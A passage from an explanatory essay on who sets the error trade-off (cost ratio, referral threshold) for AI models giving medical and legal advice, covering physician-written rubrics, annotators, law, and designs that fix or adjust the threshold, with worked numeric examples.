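### Physicians who write rubrics

HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing models, is the best-documented medical example. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 scoring criteria in total. The physicians came from 60 countries (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 checks which criteria an answer meets.

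In a rubric like this, the physician sets part of the risk posture by choosing which criteria to write. If she awards 9 points for sending the man with the tight chest to hospital, she has already decided that a 15% risk is high enough. The number of points only determines how much that advice counts compared with other qualities, such as a clear explanation.

The points matter more when physicians disagree. Suppose a hundred physicians each write a rubric for a man like him, and the rubrics differ only in that thirty award 9 points for sending him and seventy deduct 3 for sending him unnecessarily. An answer that sends him gains 270 points and loses 210, so a model trained on these scores would learn to send him, although 70% of the physicians were against it. The scale also allows a ratio of at most 10:1 between two penalties, so a physician couldn't express NICE's 32:1 in a single pair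 of criteria.

Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 such judgements and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases overall and 25.8% of those involving emergency referrals. HealthBench's creators list differences in risk tolerance among the causes. However, graders' strictness or leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so replacing a few unusual graders would hardly have changed the results. Judging an answer against a criterion is also a different task from deciding when to refer a patient.

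The physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with about 13% where the medicine itself was uncertain, which was no higher than in cases with no uncertainty. One possible reason is that they imagined the missing details differently. If they don't know how far the man lives from a hospital, one physician may picture him in the town and another on the island.

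Physicians' rubrics may also differ from the advice they give in the clinic. HealthBench Professional is a newer set of 525 conversations that medical professionals started. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, traced about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts and decisions to a guideline or a similar document. In practice, doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some of that gap comes from outdated knowledge, and some may come from doctors adapting treatment to the patient. Either way, a developer who asks doctors to write rubrics could get a different cost ratio from one who copies the same doctors' past decisions.

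The way a rubric adds up points is another choice about risk. HealthBench lets strengths make up for weaknesses. If advising the user to call an ambulance is worth 10 of 40 points, an answer that omits this advice can still score 75%. *ClinConsensus* requires an answer to meet a set of criteria together, so a good explanation can't make up for a missed emergency. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench and similar tests because people assign the weights without a clear reason for ranking one item above another. Its method generates rubrics automatically from guidelines, which leaves more of the trade-off to the committees that write the guidelines.

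HealthBench is a test, but developers can turn rubrics into training data by rewarding a model for the points it earns. *Health-SCORE* (2026) does this with a smaller set of general criteria. Two experts from the research lab spent several weeks checking a sample of 500 of the assignments behind these criteria, whereas 262 physicians worked on HealthBench for 11 months. One criterion rewards an answer for recognising life-threatening conditions and not missing any diagnosis. It doesn't penalise false alarms, so it would favour sending everyone to hospital unless other criteria offset this.

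Sometimes a model takes the place of the experts. To save the cost of labelling, Nghiem and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge answers. They compared its verdicts with their own on 200 answers and found high agreement (0.81, where 1 is perfect). Most of the team worked at Oracle, a software company, so the check shows that the model's verdicts largely matched the developers' view of which answers were too cautious, but doctors or patients might have disagreed with both the model and the developers.

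### Contractors and the public

People without medical training have shaped language models too. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) reports that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from example answers and rankings by about 40 contractors. OpenAI recruited them on crowdsourcing websites and screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. Raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many weights. A few dozen people can therefore strongly affect how a model behaves, though these contractors were not setting a medical cost ratio.

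A developer could also ask the public directly. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, fine-tuned four open models on the choices of 132 people. Each person saw 40 pairs of patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and decided which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. The researchers trained the models on 30 choices per person, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the other 10.

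| Choices offered | Before training | After training | Decision tree trained on the same choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A or B | 54–58% | 69–77% | 78% |
| Patient A, B or a coin flip | 41–46% | 56–66% | 64% |

The figures show how often each model predicted the person's choice. A decision tree, a much simpler kind of program, did about as well as the best language model. This suggests that much of the remaining error came from differences between people that couldn't be predicted from the patient descriptions.

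The models learned to hesitate, but often in the wrong cases. None of them chose the coin flip before training. Afterwards they often did, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. In more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin flip, the models did not. An advisory model trained on people's decisions could similarly learn how often to defer to a doctor without learning which patients to defer on.

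The study concerns priorities between patients and involves no probabilities, so it doesn't produce a cost ratio. It also combines all 132 people into one set of preferences, so someone who thinks drinking should never count against a patient would get the same recommendation as everyone else. The participants could weigh the three facts however they liked, but they couldn't add others, such as how long each patient had waited. The researchers who wrote the questions therefore also influenced the values the models learned.

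### Lawyers who write test questions

No public source appears to describe who labels the data used to fine-tune commercial legal models. Researchers have described how they made legal tests, which gives some idea of who might do the labeling.

In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions about law and finance, with a rubric for each. Everyone who worked on the legal questions had a law degree. For each criterion in a rubric, the professionals chose a level of importance, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight from −10 to +10. Other experts agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were valid, but this doesn't show whether they would have chosen the same weights, which matter most for a risk posture. Two lawyers could agree that an answer should warn a client about losing at trial, but one might give the warning 3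 points and the other 9.

Two Chinese projects also relied on legal experts. For *PLawBench* (2026), 39 practising lawyers and doctoral students wrote questions and reference answers, spending an average of three hours on each. *LexRubric* (2026) includes general standards for legal emergencies and answers under uncertainty, two areas where a model's risk posture would show. Three experts worked on every item in turn, and each earned between $44 and $74 per item. At those rates, a developer who needs thousands of doubtful cases near a threshold has a strong reason to use fewer lawyers, or a model, instead.

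### Competing claims to decide

Clinicians seem well placed to choose the ratio because they know better than most people what a missed emergency or an unneeded operation does to a patient, but their own risk of losing a lawsuit may also affect their choice. Kaul and Khurshid point out that following a guideline can protect a US doctor from a malpractice claim, while departing from one doesn't by itself prove negligence. They warn that answers built on guidelines may be easy to defend without being accurate.

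A doctor's fear of being sued can enter the training data without anyone noticing. Suppose she thinks a missed emergency is ten times as bad for the patient as an unneeded trip, and that a lawsuit over it would be just as bad for her as the missed emergency is for the patient. She will act on a ratio of 20:1, and a model trained on her answers will too. Letting clinicians set the trade-off also leaves open which clinicians should set it, since the 25 physicians in Chandak and colleagues' audit often disagreed.

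Fear of blame may bias lawyers in the opposite direction, because clients blame them more often for losing a trial than for failing to bring a good claim. If this fear affects how lawyers label the training data, the model will advise against too many good claims.

Paid annotators can be more numerous and varied than a panel of specialists, so one person's fears are less likely to dominate. But they follow the developer's instructions and usually see only the text of a case, so they don't know whether the hospital is full or how badly losing would hurt the client. Recruiting more annotators would average out their differences but wouldn't supply the missing facts.

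Developers can measure the threshold and change it, and regulators and courts can hold them responsible for the result. But developers also have commercial reasons to prefer one kind of error over the other. A company whose chatbot misses a heart attack may face a lawsuit and bad publicity, but it pays nothing when the chatbot sends people to a doctor unnecessarily. A company that sells contract review to save lawyers' time has a reason to flag fewer clauses. The hospital or firm that installs the model knows its own conditions better, but it may also have a financial interest, as a hospital that earns money from scans does.

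Outsiders can challenge such choices more easily when they can read the formula. Yu and colleagues describe a standard equation for estimating kidney function that used to include an adjustment for Black patients. The adjustment made the equation more accurate, but in 2020 major US hospitals began to object to it, partly because it could delay access to a transplant. A national task force then recommended a new equation without it. The hospitals could see the adjustment in the equation, but they couldn't find a cost ratio by reading a language model's weights, so they would need someone to measure and publish it.

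Patients live with the result, but their interests can conflict with other people's. Yu and colleagues give the example of a healthy 14-year-old boy who is shorter than average and might gain two centimetres from two years of daily growth hormone injections. He may think the possible gain is worth the injections, while his doctor worries about rare side effects and his insurer about the price. More medical evidence would not make them agree, because they value the outcomes differently.

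One way to divide the decision is to separate harm to the patient from harm to others. Suppose that an unneeded trip from the town clinic counts as 1 unit of harm, with 0.4 falling on the patient and 0.6 on people who wait longer because of him. A missed emergency counts as 10, so the full ratio is 10:1. A patient who considers only himself would use 10/0.4, or 25:1, and go to hospital at any risk above about 4%. If the man with the tight chest dreads hospitals so much that the trip harms him by 1.4 units, the total is 2, the ratio falls to 5:1 and the threshold rises to 17%, so he should stay at home. The man is the best judge of the 0.4 or the 1.4, but he has no special authority over the 0.6, which a hospital or a public body is better placed to set.

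A method called the standard gamble can measure how bad a patient considers a state of health. An interviewer asks the patient to choose between living in poor health for certain and a treatment that would either restore full health or kill. The interviewer varies the chance of death until the patient has no preference. If that happens at 5%, the patient rates living in poor health as 5% as bad as dying. Yu and colleagues note that such interviews take a long time, that the answers depend on how the interviewer presents the options, and that a group average may not suit any one patient. Someone with chest pain has no time for an interview, so a triage model would need answers the patient gave earlier or a default.

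### Three designs and the patients who compared them

In a *Nature Medicine* commentary, Kathleen Creel, a philosopher then at Stanford, and her colleagues compared three ways to divide the decision between software, doctors and patients. Their examples use software that estimates the chance that a spot on a scan is cancer. Stanford HAI describes the commentary in *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022).

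| Design | Who sets the threshold | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Often the programmers | Only the recommendation |
| Personal threshold | The software, from the patient's answers about risk | Only a recommendation based on those answers |
| Probability and recommendation | The doctor, with the patient's wishes in mind | Both the recommendation and the probability |

Creel and her colleagues recommend the last design. Patients in focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected the two designs that left the doctor out of the decision and preferred versions in which a doctor combines the software's probability with the patient's values. Stanford HAI doesn't report how many patients took part. The groups discussed diagnosis with a doctor present, so their preferences may not apply to someone who consults a chatbot because no doctor is available.

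Before the scan, patients would fill in a short questionnaire about their attitude to risk. For example, they would rate how strongly they agree that they would rather risk surgical complications for a benign tumour than miss a cancer. Someone still has to decide how to convert points of agreement into extra risk to set the threshold, so the author of the questionnaire would also influence the result.

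Stanford HAI's illustrations show how easily people can choose a threshold without working out the ratio of harms it implies. One example recommends a follow-up only when the chance of cancer is above 80%, whereas NICE's committee chose 3%. The 80% threshold would make a missed cancer a quarter as bad as an unneeded follow-up. The 90% threshold suggested for a patient who wants to avoid treatment would make it about a ninth as bad.

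A language model with a fixed risk posture resembles the first design because it bases its recommendations on a threshold that neither the doctor nor the patient chose. A doctor can ask the model for a probability and apply a different threshold, but this works only if the model's probability estimates are still accurate after training.

### What the law requires

NICE tells doctors to take its cancer guideline fully into account alongside each patient's needs, preferences and values, but following it is not mandatory. A doctor can therefore decide not to refer a patient with a 4% risk who understands the danger and doesn't want more tests. If a developer trains a model on the guideline's rules without that discretion, the model will apply the 3% threshold more strictly than the committee intended.

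In the US, some decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device if it advises health professionals and lets them review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Congress wrote this test into law in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration applies it. A doctor who can read a model's reasons but doesn't know its threshold can review only part of that basis. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exemption.

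The EU's AI Act classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk. Once its rules for such systems apply, the people who oversee a system must be able to overrule it, and developers will have to document their design choices and how they labelled their data. These records could help an investigator find out who set the relative weight given to different kinds of error. But neither the EU rules nor the US test appears to require developers to state that weight or give patients a say in it.

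The AI Act lists systems that help judges among its high-risk uses, but not systems that advise private clients. The American Bar Association's model rules are clearer about who decides, since they require a lawyer to follow the client's decision on whether to settle. A lawyer who passes on an AI model's advice to accept $35,000 must still leave that choice to the client, who would choose better if she knew that the model recommends trial only when the chance of winning is above 70%.

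## Fixing the trade-off in training or leaving it adjustable

A client who could cope with losing at trial may want her lawyer's model to recommend trial when her chance of winning is at least 55%, instead of 70%. Whether anyone can make that change without retraining the model depends on where in the system the developer put the trade-off. The table compares four designs, using the example of the island clinic buying the town clinic's model and wanting to change its ratio from 10:1 to 3:1.

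| Design | How the island gets 3:1 | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Posture fixed in the weights | Retrains the model or buys another | Wrong advice wherever the stakes differ |
| Cost ratio in the prompt | Edits the instructions | The model ignores the ratio or adjusts too little |
| Threshold outside the model | Changes a number in separate software | The model ranks patients badly, or its estimates change meaning |
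| Risk level as a trained input | Changes the input | Training never taught the model to respond to it |

A developer can also train several fixed models and let each customer choose one. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained such a set on logic puzzles. A correct answer earned one point, declining to answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost points, with a different penalty for each model. Each model tended to do best when the test penalty was close to the one used in its training. A clinic that knew its ratio could pick from such a set, but the developer would have to train, test and store every version.

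### A cost ratio in the prompt

Yamin and colleagues tested whether the models in their triage study follow a stated ratio by giving them seven ratios between 1:100 and 100:1, including equal costs. The matching thresholds run from 99% down to 1%. The prompt listed the cost of each error and asked for the decision with the lowest expected cost. A model that puts the man with the tight chest at 15% should send him at 10:1 and keep him at 5:1, where the threshold is 17%. The researchers then inferred the ratio each model had applied.

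| Model and setting | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, even with minimal reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek V4 models, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek V4 models, without reasoning | Hardly moved, and kept a low threshold throughout |

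The models in the last row kept referring patients readily even when the prompt described unnecessary referrals as much worse than missed emergencies. Results were similar when the prompt gave the threshold itself ("at least 0.09") instead of the relative severity of the two errors, so converting a ratio into a threshold probably wasn't the main obstacle.

Stated ratios also helped when the researchers counted the edge cases as emergencies. At 5:1 and 10:1, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly 30%, while unnecessary referrals increased only slightly.

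A model that follows the ratio closely still applies it to its own estimates. If it wrongly puts the man at 6%, then when told 10:1, it will keep him, even though it has followed the instruction perfectly. A clinic can compensate for a weak response to the ratio more easily than for a wrong estimate. If a model told 10:1 behaves as though the ratio were 6:1, the clinic can try 20:1 and measure again, although this stops working once the model no longer responds to larger numbers.

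A model that follows instructions exactly will also follow mistaken ones. If someone swaps the two numbers in the ratio and enters 1:10 instead of 10:1, the threshold rises from 9% to 91%, and the model would advise patients with an 80% chance of an emergency to stay home.

### Forty examples in the prompt

Wang and colleagues had no such success with examples in the prompt. Giving their models up to 40 labelled gambles, with instructions to work out the logic behind the choices, brought them no closer to a target utility function. Other wordings of the prompt didn't help either.

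The models are one possible reason for the difference. Wang and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025 with seven or eight billion parameters, while the triage study used much newer ones, most of them probably far larger.

The task was also harder because the model had to infer a whole function from examples and then apply it, instead of being given a ratio. Many examples contain little information about that function. For example, a coin flip between $100 and $400 is worth $246 under one of the target functions and $214 under another, so a choice between the coin flip and a sure sum distinguishes the two functions only if the sum lies between those amounts. The labels were also partly random, so some of the 40 choices favored the option worth less under the target function.

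A third difference is that Wang and colleagues limited every answer to 50 tokens and asked for a single letter, which left little room to calculate. In the triage study, GPT-5-mini barely responded to an explicit ratio when it used minimal reasoning, so the older models might have ignored a stated ratio too. Neither team gave the same model both kinds of prompt, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

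Small models do respond to cruder instructions. The same models changed their questionnaire answers when told to act as cautious or aggressive investors. A clinic could probably make a small local model more cautious by telling it to act as a cautious doctor, but it is unlikely to get a 10:1 trade-off that way.

### A threshold outside the model

A clinic can avoid relying on the model to follow a stated trade-off by asking it only for a probability and letting ordinary software make the decision. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the decision threshold from cases that local clinicians have reviewed. The clinic states its target ratio, collects the model's estimate for each reviewed case, and adds up the errors at every possible threshold, weighted by that ratio. It then uses the threshold with the lowest total.

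Suppose clinicians have reviewed 500 patients and the model's estimates of emergency risk are too low. The model assigned 100 patients to each of five risk levels, 1%, 3%, 6%, 15% and 40%, but the numbers of emergencies in those groups were 2, 6, 15, 35 and 70. The table measures harm in units of one unnecessary trip or transfer.

| Send everyone the model puts at | Sent unnecessarily | Missed emergencies | Cost at 10:1 (town) | Cost at 3:1 (island) |
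|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 372 | 0 | 372 | 372 |
| 3% or more | 274 | 2 | 294 | 280 |
| 6% or more | 180 | 8 | **260** | 204 |
| 15% or more | 95 | 23 | 325 | **164** |
| 40% or more | 30 | 58 | 610 | 204 |

The town should send every patient whose risk the model estimates at 6% or more. That includes the man with the tight chest, whose estimated risk is 6% although his true risk is 15%. If the town had used the formula's 9% threshold, it would have kept him and 99 similar patients, and the cost would have been 325 instead of 260. The island should send only patients with an estimated risk of 15% or more, so it keeps him.

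The method works despite the poor estimates because it uses only their order. If the model halved all its estimates, the clinic would find a lower threshold and send the same patients. The clinic can also put the correction in the prompt. Any threshold above 3% and up to 6% sends the same patients here, and 5% corresponds to a ratio of 19:1. The town could therefore give 19:1 to a model that follows the stated ratio to get the results it wants from 10:1.

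Changing the threshold can't fix a model that ranks cases in the wrong order. If a model gives severe asthma attacks lower estimates than sprained ankles, every threshold that sends the asthma patients to emergency care also sends the patients with sprained ankles. A threshold can also be wrong because too few cases were reviewed. In the example, finding 10 emergencies instead of 6 in the 3% group would have moved the town's best threshold down to 3%, and chance alone would produce 10 or more about 8% of the time. The operating points that Yamin and colleagues publish are the best possible for the vignettes used to choose them, so a clinic would probably get somewhat worse results on new patients.

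The relation between estimates and outcomes also has to stay the same; otherwise the clinic has to review new cases. For example, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate checker to estimate whether each of Qwen3-14B's answers to general knowledge questions was right, and software showed the answer only if the estimate passed a threshold. Compared with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence, the checker raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, using the calibration from the first set, the checker still beat the filter but scored worse than a system that never answers.

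An outside threshold is also awkward in a conversation. If the software refers a patient whom the model was about to reassure, the model's text has to match that decision. The software could give the model the action to recommend and have it write the advice accordingly.

### The risk level as a trained input

Training can also teach a model to use whatever costs the prompt gives it. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, which shares three authors with the triage study, tried this on six small models with roughly 2 to 12 billion weights. Before training, the models did badly, acting against their own estimates and changing those estimates when the prompt mentioned costs. Small models matter because some hospitals can't send patient data to an outside company and need a model that runs on their own computers.

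The researchers built their cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education, and used five of them only for testing. In one case, a model estimates the probability that a student will drop out, then decides whether to offer support. Unneeded support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support when the probability is above 9%. The researchers first asked each model for the probability five times without mentioning costs, and averaged its answers. They then used SFT to train the model to give that average and choose the action it implied at each of five cost ratios, from 1:10 to 10:1.

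The trained models applied stated costs much more consistently, and in many cases the improvement carried over to new subjects and wordings. But the training targets were the models' own probabilities, not real outcomes, so a model that underestimated dropout would continue to do so. The clinic would still need to check the estimates against reviewed cases.

Other versions of the training replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence, such as how long the support takes. The models learned to name the missing cost and decline to decide, but this made them worse at deciding when both costs were present. The researchers therefore split the work between two models, one to check for the costs and another to decide. The pair gave the best overall accuracy for five of the six models. A triage service built this way could ask the island clinic for its ratio instead of silently using the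 town's.

Reinforcement learning has been less reliable for this purpose. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) put a randomly chosen confidence threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match. The model made fewer errors overall but did not learn to adapt to the threshold, which the paper attributes to noisy training. Thresholds could fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, and the penalty rose from 1 point at 50% to 99 points at 99%. Terven and colleagues used only three training thresholds and also found no consistent gain, though each run trained on just 504 questions.

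In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different kind of setting, which controls how much training concentrates on a model's worst answers. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times and scores 9 eight times, 2 once and −4 once, while a second model scores 6 every time. The setting is the percentage of answers, counted from the worst up, whose scores are averaged. This average is called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). At 100%, all ten answers count and the first model is better, with an average of 7 against 6. At 20%, only the worst two count and the second model is better, with an average of 6 against −1.

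Liu and colleagues trained one model at five settings, from 10% to 90%, and tested it at settings in between. They added a small network that turns the setting into a mixture of extra weights, increasing the model's size by about 1%. This worked better than writing the setting in the prompt, even when they trained the model with such prompts. The table gives results for one task that rewards harmless answers and another that rewards positive film reviews. Higher scores are better, and the two tasks use different scales.

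| Model | Harmless answers, worst 20% | Harmless answers, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, setting in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Trained only at 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model did well at both settings. On harmless answers, though, the model fixed at 10% did almost as well everywhere, so adjustability added little. It added more on film reviews, where the cautious model did worse at the 80% setting, although scores varied by about 0.2 between runs.

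These results come from Pythia-70M, a model about a hundredth the size of those Wang and colleagues trained. Liu and colleagues repeated the work on models with 2.8 and 8 billion weights, but none of their tasks involved professional advice. Their setting can discourage a model from occasionally giving a terrible answer, but it isn't a cost ratio, so someone still has to decide how bad it is to send the man with the tight chest to hospital unnecessarily. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for choosing the setting.

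### When to fix the posture

A fixed posture suits a single narrow service, such as a telephone line for one hospital, where everyone agrees on how to weigh the possible errors. Nobody needs to adjust it, and the developer has only one behaviour to test. An adjustable model needs testing across its whole range, as Yamin and colleagues recommend, because good results at a 10:1 weighting don't guarantee good results at 3:1.

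Fixing the trade-off in training also makes sense when users shouldn't be able to change it. A patient who dreads hospitals could get a model that follows his instructions to raise its threshold for sending him to one. The threshold can also be kept in separate software, where nothing the patient says will change it, although he can still lower the model's risk estimate by playing down his symptoms.

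A model that ignores instructions already has a fixed risk posture, which nobody may have chosen. Fine-tuning can replace it with a deliberate one, but if the model ranks patients well, a threshold applied outside the model will achieve this without retraining. The case for putting the posture in the weights is therefore strongest when no other software processes the model's output before the reader sees it, as when clinics download a model and consult it in open conversation.

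Fixing the trade-off in training is a poor choice when one model serves places with different stakes, or when the harm from each kind of error changes faster than the developer can retrain. A crowded emergency department, for example, may need a different trade-off by the evening. Fixing it is also risky when professionals use the model's probabilities to make their own decisions, since training on cautious labels may inflate those probabilities. The developer also has to repeat the training each time it moves to a newer base model, whereas a clinic that sets a threshold outside the model only has to review some cases again.

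### A default with limits

A developer can combine the designs by training a safe default and letting each institution move the threshold within limits. Liu and colleagues recommend something similar for medical and legal uses: a tested range of settings, a log of every choice, and human oversight. For the town and island clinics, it could work like this:

1. The developer fine-tunes the model to 10:1 and measures the result.
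2. Separate software asks the model for a probability and compares it with the clinic's threshold.
3. A clinic can choose any ratio from 3:1 to 20:1. The software rejects other values and uses 10:1 until someone enters a valid one.
4. The software logs each change, and clinicians regularly review a sample of cases to update the thresholds.

The reason to train a default into the model is that it still applies if the software fails or a doctor talks to the model directly.

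With these limits, a patient with a true risk above 25% always goes to hospital and one below about 5% never does. Clinics can disagree only about the patients in between, including the man with the tight chest, who goes to hospital if he is in the town but not if he is on the island. If someone enters 1:10 by mistake, the software rejects it.

The thresholds have to match the fine-tuned model's estimates, or the caution may count twice. The last column of this table shows where they would have to be if training had multiplied the odds by ten:

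| Setting | Send above a true risk of | Threshold on the model's inflated scale |
|---|---|---|
| 20:1, the most cautious allowed | 5% | 33% |
| 10:1, the default | 9% | 50% |
| 3:1, the least cautious allowed | 25% | 77% |

That model would put the man at 64%. If the island left its threshold at 25%, it would fly him out despite having chosen 3:1.

Limits on the ratio do some harm at clinics whose right ratio falls outside them. A clinic that should use 2:1 but has to settle for 3:1 can cause a patient extra harm equal to as much as 0.25 of the harm from an unnecessary referral. Under a fixed 10:1 posture, that fraction could reach 0.73.

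A safe default is harder to identify in legal advice. With the $100,000 claim, $35,000 offer and $20,000 in trial costs, a multinational should go to trial only if its chance of winning is above 55%. The builder with $25,000 in savings would have $60,000 if she settled, $105,000 if she won and $5,000 if she lost. If equal percentage changes in her wealth matter equally to her, she should go to trial only if her chance is above 82%. A developer who limited the threshold to a range that seemed generous, such as 50% to 75%, would prevent the model from giving the right advice to the builder, who has more to lose.
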